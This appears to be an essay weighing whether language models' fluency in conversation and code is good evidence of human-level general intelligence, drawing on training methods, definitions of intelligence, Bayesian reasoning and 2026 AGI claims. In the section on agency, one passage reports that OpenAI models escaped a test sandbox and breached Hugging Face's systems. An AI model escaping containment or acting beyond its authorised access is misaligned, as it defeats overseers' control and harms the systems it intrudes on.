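# Whether Fluent Conversation and Coding Are Good Evidence of General Intelligence

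## What fluency, general intelligence and evidence mean here

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on these models. The models converse and write computer programs well enough that many people think they have human-level general intelligence, or close to it. A machine with human-level general intelligence is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Musser reported in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that OpenAI was describing AGI as perhaps already here, or close, with the release of its model Astra. Researchers had been more skeptical of earlier systems. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers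 in the winter of 2024–25, and 29% agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent at all.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. The way a system was trained also affects how strong its fluency is as evidence of general intelligence.

### How a language model is made

Developers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximises:

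$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

θ stands for the weights, D for the collection of texts, x for one text of T tokens, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for everything before it. P_θ is the probability that the network assigns, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over the collection. The formula has no term for truth, so training adjusts the weights to fit false sentences in the collection just as it does true ones. Still, a network that predicts textbooks well must somehow store much of what they contain.

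*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of one openly published family of models. The larger of its two sizes, with 32 billion weights, processed about 5.5 trillion tokens in this first stage. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need some 31,000 years to read that much. Olmo 3 is still a modest project. Its makers put the computing cost at $2.75 million, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

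The network that comes out of this stage continues texts. Ask it a question and it may well produce a list of further questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Turning it into something that answers takes training on human preferences, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses.
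2. The model generates several responses to the same request, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

People preferred the responses of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained this way, to those of much bigger models that weren't. But the process reinforces whatever the raters like, so it favours true answers when raters can check the claims and answers that look right when they can't. Some developers now let another language model do the ranking, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases.

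The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the model gets a reward only if the result is correct. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this as a method for domains where developers can construct prompts with verifiable answers. Those domains include much of mathematics and programming but very little of ordinary conversation. A model's fluency in code therefore has a partly different origin from its fluency in conversation, because the model was rewarded for writing programs that worked.

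Users rarely interact with a model by itself. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software, and some of what looks like the model's ability comes from these additions.

### Fluency, and what it leaves open

Fluency here means quickly producing well-formed, relevant and confident text or code across many subjects. This definition doesn't require the text to be true or the code to work.

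The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example adapted from real responses. Two systems get a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One answers that it is a sugar cube, explains line by line how a sugar cube fits, and praises the wordplay. The other writes out its intermediate reasoning, considers a pencil and a candle, and settles on the correct answer, a coffee bean. The two replies are about equally well written, so a reader who did not know the answer could not use fluency to pick the right one.

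Psychologists who test people also distinguish fluency from accuracy. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between retrieval fluency, the speed and ease with which someone produces ideas from memory, and retrieval precision, the accuracy of what they retrieve. The paper treats false statements by language models as a problem of retrieval precision.

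A language model can even get worse at recalling facts as it gets better at conversation. Ettinger and colleagues compared their newest 32-billion-weight model with an instruction-following model of the same size from their previous generation. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges replies to general requests, the score rose from 38.0 to 69.1. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 37.2 to 30.9. These results are not evidence of a general trade-off, because they come from one pair of mid-sized models, and the newer model did better than its predecessor on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

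Understanding is harder to define. Here, someone understands a subject if they can draw the consequences of what they say about it, notice when a changed detail changes the answer, and apply it to a case they have not met. Someone can produce a fluent paragraph with or without these abilities, so an observer has to ask further questions to find out whether they have them. Consciousness is a separate question. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean something like having a soul or being conscious. None of the meanings of general intelligence below requires consciousness, so the question can be set aside.

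### Four meanings of general intelligence

A working definition of general intelligence is the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers stress different parts of this definition, and fluency is much better evidence for some parts than for others.

**Breadth of tasks performed.** Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of mental work it can do and how well it does it. They split this into ten abilities worth ten points each, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of new memories. A pocket calculator clearly falls short because it can only do arithmetic, even though it does that better than any human. For this reason, Musser treats level of performance and generality as separate dimensions. Morris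 and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that their scale rates the Go-playing program AlphaGo as virtuoso in performance and narrow in generality.

An educated adult meets this standard by definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), however, argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts much of this, noting that people cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and plan badly beyond a few years. Human intelligence is general across the tasks that people meet and care about. That is enough here, since the inference in question is about *human-level* intelligence.

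If general intelligence means breadth, fluency is direct evidence of it, because a conversation that ranges competently over contract law, baking and thermodynamics is a sample of that breadth. The sample is biased, though, because all of it is text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, 57 points out of 100, including all ten for reading and writing, all ten for mathematics, and none for storing new memories. Hours of excellent conversation would not have revealed the zero for memory. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach because the list of tasks never ends, and because a large enough collection of narrow skills can nearly satisfy the definition without being what anyone meant by it.

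**Efficiency in learning new skills.** Chollet himself defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone doesn't show how intelligent a system is, because developers can increase it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on file. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game with almost no ability to generalise.

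The calculator scores zero under this meaning because it never learns anything. The adult scores well because most people can pick up a new card game in an evening. Ordinary fluent conversation shows little, since it results from training on trillions of tokens and an observer usually can't tell how close the topic is to something in the training data. Watching the model learn would count as evidence, for example when a user invents a notation, explains it once and sees the model use it correctly on a hard case. Chollet designed the puzzles in his ARC test to measure this kind of learning.

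**Success across many environments.** Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled dozens of older definitions down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward stays bounded, μ is one of these environments, and V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

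Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it collects reward in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions led to reward would rank above it. A calculator, which does not act to gain reward, scores no higher than Deep Blue. It is less clear how a human adult would score. Legg and Hutter thought that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, but nobody can check this because K is not computable.

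Conversation and code let people set a model an unusually wide range of goals, but V measures whether the model reaches those goals, not how fluent it is. A model that talks well about fixing a server but leaves it broken scores nothing in that environment.

**The common factor in human test scores.** Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in a technical sense for a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and Charles Spearman called the factor suggested by this pattern *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this research. An adult's *g* can be estimated from a varied set of tests, but a calculator could do only one or two of them.

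*g* summarises differences among people. Those who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so fluency might seem to be stronger evidence of general intelligence in this sense than in the others. But whether a language model that converses well is also likely to be good at other things depends on whether scores correlate across *models*, which human data cannot show.

Most researchers look for more in intelligence than a long list of things a system can already do. When Højer and colleagues asked which criteria matter for intelligence, 86% of respondents chose generalisation to new situations and 83% chose adaptability, while 74% chose solving problems in a familiar domain.

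### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The rule for how far it should move an opinion is a form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

H is the hypothesis that a given model has general intelligence in some stated sense, ¬H is its denial, and E is the observation that the model is fluent. P(H) is the probability someone gave H before taking E into account, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. The left side is the posterior odds, and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fluency if the model has general intelligence divided by its probability if the model lacks it.

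Suppose someone starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 10%. A ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, about 18%, and a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 9, about 53%. Any ratio above 1 makes the observation *some* evidence. *Good* evidence here means a ratio of roughly 10 or more. This threshold is a convention, but some threshold is necessary because people easily move from "this counts in favour" to "this shows it". *Proof* would need an observation that could not occur if the hypothesis were false, which would make the bottom of the ratio zero. Good evidence can still leave a claim improbable. A ratio of 10 raises a probability of one in a thousand to about 1%.

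Most of the dispute over fluency is about the bottom of that fraction. Chollet's remarks on chess show why. We can safely conclude that a person who plays chess at master level is intelligent, because people are born knowing nothing about chess and have to use general abilities to learn it. Very few people without those abilities could reach that level, so the ratio is high. Deep Blue played even better, but engineers built it to play chess, so the ratio for such a machine is close to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the player acquired the skill, and a language model acquired its fluency through a process that selects for fluent text.

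The top of the fraction need not be near 1 either. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so it is possible to have general ability without fluency.

Nobody can look these probabilities up, because practically every fluent speaker anyone had met until a few years ago was human, and there is no record of how often fluent machines turn out to have general intelligence. People can argue about whether a ratio is nearer 2 or 50, and sometimes an experiment narrows the range. It is also wrong to multiply the odds by the full ratio again for every impressive exchange. Once a model has been fluent on fifty topics, everyone expects it to be fluent on the next, whether or not it has general intelligence, so one more fluent exchange barely changes the odds.

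## The argument from fluency to general intelligence, premise by premise

People who come away from a good conversation with a language model believing that it has general intelligence seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system converses and writes code fluently across many subjects.
2. In people, such fluency reliably accompanies general intelligence.
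3. The same link holds for machines, because general intelligence best explains the behaviour.
4. Therefore the system has general intelligence near the human level.

Premise 1 is an observation that anyone with access to a current model can quickly check. It covers less than it seems to, because fluent text can be false and fluent code may not run.

Premise 2 is a generalisation about people. Someone who can hold an unrehearsed conversation about tax law, chemistry and cookery can usually also learn a new job or pick up an unfamiliar game. A counterexample would be someone who talked well about everything, even under questioning, but could do little else, and such people are rare. People who have general ability without fluency, as some people with brain damage do, are not counterexamples.

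Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines. This step needs separate support, because traits that occur together in one group may not occur together in another. Flying birds have feathers, for example, but aeroplanes fly without them. The usual support is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. The best available explanation can still be wrong, so the conclusion is only probable even if all three premises are true. The premises also don't support the words "near the human level", because a system might need some general intelligence to converse as it does and still have much less than an adult.

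The main objections bear on different parts of the argument:

| Objection | Where it bears |
|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods as fluently as truths | Premise 1: less of the fluency is competence than it seems |
| Whoever gives a demonstration chooses the examples | Premise 1: the range of subjects may be narrower than the observer thinks |
| A human programmer guides the model and repairs its code | Premise 1: part of the skill belongs to the person |
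| People readily credit a fluent speaker with intelligence | Premise 3: the link may seem obvious only from habit |
| Training on human text could produce fluency without general intelligence | Premise 3: there is a rival explanation |
| Performance can fall after a change that should not matter | Premise 3: general intelligence would lead one to expect steadier results |
| Abilities that go together in people may come apart in models | Premise 3: the link may be peculiar to people |
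| Models may do badly at unfamiliar tasks or paid work | The conclusion itself |

An objection to a premise takes away a reason for believing the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true.

### The version of 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford defended the conclusion early, in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models then behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many different jobs. They argue that the flaws of early models likewise do not count against their generality.

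The essay argues that language models are general in five respects: the topics they can discuss, the tasks they can perform, the kinds of input they can take (such as images and sound), the languages they can use, and the way they take instructions. The argument depends most on the last. A model can pick up a task from the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A language model can attempt anything that a user can describe, unlike earlier systems, which did only what their engineers had planned for.

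This supports premise 3, since narrow skills alone would not explain success at tasks that nobody had trained the model to do. But it is not an argument from fluency, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against confusing fluency with intelligence. They call the mistake the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously. They also accept that passing an exam is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. We assume that a person who passes a law exam can do a range of related things, while developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question in the exam.

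"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" claimed that models were competent at nearly any information task people can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. That class of tasks is very large, but it leaves out much of what an adult does. Even within the class, the claim was generous in 2023, since the essay itself says that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes. By 2026, defenders of the same conclusion could point to gold-medal scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

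### The *Nature* comment

The fullest defence so far is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer that it does and that the evidence is clear. The Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes long passages from the comment, and philosophers dispute them in the replies.

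Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They assume that people meet this definition. They do not think any exact threshold exists, so they reason from clear cases on either side. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, humanlike thinking or superhuman abilities. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

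The comment sorts the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, which one 2025 model did in an experiment.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
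- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because hardly any human would reach it. The evidence on the third tier has also been changing. AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question in mathematics. An unreleased model had generated the proof, and independent mathematicians still had to examine it.

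Fluent conversation alone places a system only in the comment's lowest tier. The comment is persuasive mainly because of its expert tier, where problems have checkable answers. Someone who accepts its conclusion because of the olympiad results has therefore not accepted the argument from fluency.

### Agency, bodies and slow learning

*Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (Mindplex, 2026) counts ten objections that the comment answers. Three of the answers affect what "general intelligence" has to mean.

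One objection is that language models lack agency. Chen and colleagues agree that models do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, and argue that an oracle that answered accurately whenever someone asked would be intelligent even if it never started anything. This is a good answer if general intelligence means breadth of tasks performed. Legg and Hutter's measure does not require self-chosen goals either, since the environment supplies the reward. However, Will Conner, replying at Daily Nous, holds that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and the oracle example gives no reason to reject that requirement.

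Events in the summer of 2026 also qualify the factual side of the answer. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions the July disclosure that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. People had started that test without intending a break-in, so a system that needs a person to start it may still choose steps the person never wanted.

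Another objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he came to rely on text and synthesised speech. Conner answers that the usual reason for requiring a body is that one must respond to feedback from one's surroundings, which is different from being able to move. Software can provide some of this feedback, for instance when a coding system runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Hawking is a weaker example than the alien because he had a body all his life and learned about the world through it.

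The third objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. The comment's reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but most people asked which of the two was more intelligent would want to know how long each had taken. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and on that definition the nine-year difference is what should be measured. The reply works only for readers who already take intelligence to be a level of performance.

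### "Intelligence" and "general intelligence"

Several critics noticed that the examples of the alien and the oracle support a weaker claim than the comment's argument requires. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, points out that the opening definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The radio alien may well be intelligent, but it might not have *general* intelligence on this definition, because it cannot do those tasks. Conner makes the same objection to another of the comment's examples, a brain kept alive in a vat. Our willingness to call such a brain intelligent does not settle whether it is generally intelligent.

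*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, identifies another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so the label suggests much more than the comment's authors intend, although they distinguish the two. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to the comment's title question would be yes in one sense and no in another.

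Chen and colleagues can partly defend themselves by pointing to the word "almost", because a system could fail at tasks involving movement and still manage nearly everything else. They could also restrict the definition to tasks set and answered in text, and the alien and the oracle would then qualify easily. But that would narrow their conclusion to something like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that models are general across language tasks, and "human-level" would always need a qualification.

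### Equal standards and unequal evidence

Chen and colleagues appeal to fairness throughout the comment. They observe that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they ask us to treat machines the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models already provide.

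A demand for equal standards can mean that the same abilities count as general intelligence in a machine as in a person. This is fair, and it answers some common objections. For example, a machine doesn't have to win a Nobel Prize to be generally intelligent, because people don't have to either.

The demand can also mean that the same conversation should change an observer's opinion by the same amount whoever produces it, but this does not follow. The philosopher Tim Maudlin explains why with an example at Daily Nous. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. The fruit looks the same in both cases, but in the second, something that isn't real fruit is more likely to look that way.

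Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose an observer spends an hour in a good conversation about tax law, chemistry and cookery with a speaker who also writes a short program that works. Call this evidence E, and let H be the hypothesis that the speaker has general intelligence near the human level. *All the probabilities in the table are invented*, and every row starts with a 10% probability of H so that the rows are comparable.

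| Speaker | P(E) if H is true | P(E) if H is false | Likelihood ratio | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A person without help | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 97% |
| A person who may be reading from a hidden phone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 36% |
| A machine trained on human text | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 15% |
| The same machine, if other explanations of its fluency are poor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 68% |

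For the unaided person, the first probability is only 0.30, because most intelligent people could not talk well about all three subjects and also write the program. The ratio is still high, because almost nobody without general intelligence could do all of this. A machine trained on human text is more likely to produce the conversation if it has general intelligence. But if the training alone is enough, the machine is also quite likely to produce the conversation without general intelligence, so the ratio is close to 1.

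The person with the hidden phone is relevant to the charge of bias because the observer discounts that conversation too, even though the speaker is human. The phone offers another way to produce the answers. The observer applies the same rule to every speaker and gets different results because their circumstances differ.

We also need less evidence about people because we are already nearly certain that an ordinary adult we meet has general intelligence. If the starting probability is 99%, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it only to about 99.5%. We were almost convinced before the conversation began, so we accept a few remarks from a stranger as sufficient.

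A defender of the comment can fairly answer that 0.60 is far too high for the machine, and that nothing short of general intelligence is likely to sustain such a conversation. If that is right, the ratio is 19, as in the last row of the table, and the conversation would be good evidence, though it would still leave H far from certain. The disagreement is then about how well rival explanations account for fluent conversation, and an appeal to fairness cannot settle that. Maudlin raises the oldest rival explanation, an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input. The comment's expert tier helps its case here, because stored text is a less plausible explanation for solving a new problem with a checkable answer than for a pleasant talk about cookery.

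### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. In the usual history, as Mindplex gives it, critics put computers' mastery of chess down to brute-force calculation. When language models wrote poetry and passed law exams, critics called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training text.

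Critics had a good reason to give up chess, however. Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win without general abilities, so they could drop the test without changing what they meant by intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that insufficient tests should be amended. They also think critics do useful work when they devise new tests on which current models do poorly.

The complaint is fairer when a new test asks for more than most people can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up ten tasks and, according to AGI Society, proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions three of the tasks: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film,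 and mastering a new video game within hours. Most adults can laugh at the right moments, but hardly any could write the screenplay, so a machine that can't write it does no worse on that task than nearly everyone else.

Forrester makes this criticism in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and adds that Marcus had earlier helped to develop a different definition of AGI, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. But proposing a second, harder standard moves the goalposts only if a system had already met the first, and GPT-5 fell well short of it. A newer model may score far higher, in which case its defenders should report the score. Unlike most informal tests, the ten tasks come with a pass mark that both sides can hold each other to, so neither can pick the standard after seeing the results.

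People who announce the arrival of AGI also change their standards, and their claims cannot all refer to the same threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the most important parts of AGI existed in 2023. Chen and colleagues found the evidence for AGI clear in February 2026. Seven months later, OpenAI released a model that the company's president suggested might mark the creation of AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

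OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might later look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". A video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while handling other tasks, such as booking a tennis court. The Next Web, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), quotes him as saying "I think we're there" and leaving readers to decide whether the model qualifies.

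Brockman named no test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "this almost blurry thing" and said, in effect, that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. He described Turing's test at some length, but as the idea that first drew him to the field. His closest approach to a criterion was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. This is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than to fluency, and it could become a test if someone specified what the system had to learn and how quickly.

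OpenAI was more cautious in writing. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. They do include many benchmark results, so Brockman could have based his claim on tests but chose not to. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which no amount of good conversation could satisfy. A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

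Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further on 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, crediting Astra. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), notes that he did not define the term. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg points out that his September post did not mention that standard. She asked Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whether Astra could build such a company. Luria thought it could in theory, but called the matter hypothetical until somebody sees it happen.

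Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's statement is weak evidence because he had reason to welcome Astra as AGI whether or not it was, and would have been about as likely to do so either way. Brockman also had a product to sell, but he had worked with the model and could have seen things that outsiders had not. For that knowledge to be useful to anyone else, he would have had to say what Astra did that a system without general intelligence could not.

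## Whether something other than general intelligence could explain the fluency

The argument's third premise is that general intelligence best explains why language models converse and write code so well. It fails if something else explains their fluency just as well. Philosophers described one rival explanation decades before these models existed, and researchers can now test others by looking inside the models.

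### A table of every conversation

In principle, a machine could converse well just by looking up its replies. The philosopher Ned Block made this idea famous in 1981 with *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

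McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, explains how Block's machine works. Its makers would take every conversation that a judge and a machine could type in one hour, and store only those in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge typed something, the machine would find the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, pick one at random and type the reply that comes next. McDermott adds that each reply would need timings, because a judge would notice if the machine answered 40,803 divided by 203 as quickly as the sum of two small numbers.

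This machine would hold a sensible conversation for an hour, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who selected them. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself, a view Block calls psychologism.

Under psychologism, a system can be intelligent even if it works differently from people. Block imagines Martians who behave exactly like us but whose minds work quite differently. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. He objects to the lookup table because looking up a stored reply takes no thought.

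McDermott doubts that even Block's table is clearly unintelligent. Suppose scientists had an accurate computer model of a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. An automatic process could, in principle, do this to the model for every possible conversation, and the result would be Block's table. Nobody would have chosen the replies, so Block could no longer credit the intelligence to human authors. McDermott argues that anyone who thinks the original program has a mind should say the same of the stored version. One could answer that any thinking took place earlier, when the process worked out the replies. On either view, the good replies came from intelligence, which is relevant to language models because they learn from text that intelligent people wrote.

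But no one could build the table. Even if the judge could say only 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns could go in 10⁹⁰ different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that his argument requires the machine to be logically possible, not feasible (quoted in Podchaser's *The mind as computer 1*). This is a good answer if he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, since one possible counterexample refutes a definition.

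A lookup table is a poor explanation of an actual speaker's fluency, because the chance that the speaker is such a table is practically zero. The possibility therefore adds almost nothing to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of fluent conversation without general intelligence. It shows that conversation can't prove intelligence, but leaves open whether conversation is good evidence of it. McDermott mentions that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing's test on similar grounds, reading Turing as claiming only that, in the real world, whatever does well in the test thinks.

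A language model is also far too small to be such a table. The 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. That isn't enough space to store a reply for every conversation, so the model has to compute its replies. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that models do reproduce some passages from their training data, especially standard wording and famous texts, but that most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. Copying may therefore explain a particular answer, which researchers can sometimes check by searching the training data, but it doesn't explain fluency in general.

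### How the system was made

In his comments at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin draws a further lesson from the table. He says that we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have reason to think that they produce their behaviour in a similar enough way. We have more reason to think this when we know that a speaker is a human being with an ordinary brain than when we know that engineers built it.

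A model's training explains some of its answers much better than others. The same is true of a person who may be reading answers from a hidden phone that offers only a search engine. The phone easily explains how the person knew the date of a treaty, but it is a much worse explanation of a good reply to a question that the listener has just made up about the person's previous remark. As evidence of intelligence, the listener should discount the date heavily and the reply only a little. Maudlin is therefore right that the phone matters, but how much it matters varies from one answer to the next.

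Chen and colleagues use the example of an alien heard by radio in their *Nature* comment. We would call it intelligent without knowing anything about its body, which seems to count against Maudlin. Maudlin replies that we would still be assuming something about its history. Even a silicon alien would presumably have evolved, somewhat as we did, and this makes intelligence a more plausible explanation of what it says.

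Suppose instead that the signal comes from an automatic probe that has received human broadcasts for eighty years and adjusted itself to transmit more of the same. Its excellent English would tell us much less about the probe, though we would still think highly of whoever built it. We would want to hear something it could not have picked up from the broadcasts. The alien in the original example is convincing partly because we imagine a different history for it, so the example supports Maudlin.

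Maudlin goes too far in another comment, though. When a reader asked whether he could ever count a system very unlike us as intelligent on the basis of its performance alone, he said no and gave the look-up table as proof. But he also says that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and the table couldn't plausibly explain any real conversation. If nothing in a system's history explains its performance well, the performance is evidence of intelligence, however strange the system is. Maudlin also doesn't say how similar to us a system has to be, and Block's Martians suggest that the similarity needn't be close.

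Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe, citing language models as proof. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Two replies to the *Nature* comment

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism of language models already explains what they do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. Engineers designed language models, he says, and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, he would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

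Vannacci is right that we know more about where a model's fluency came from than the black-box comparison suggests. But no machine could meet his requirement, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, and this would be true even of a computer as intelligent as a person. It may be true of people too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human remark in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. A full account of the mechanism doesn't rule out intelligence as an explanation, because the mechanism might produce intelligence.

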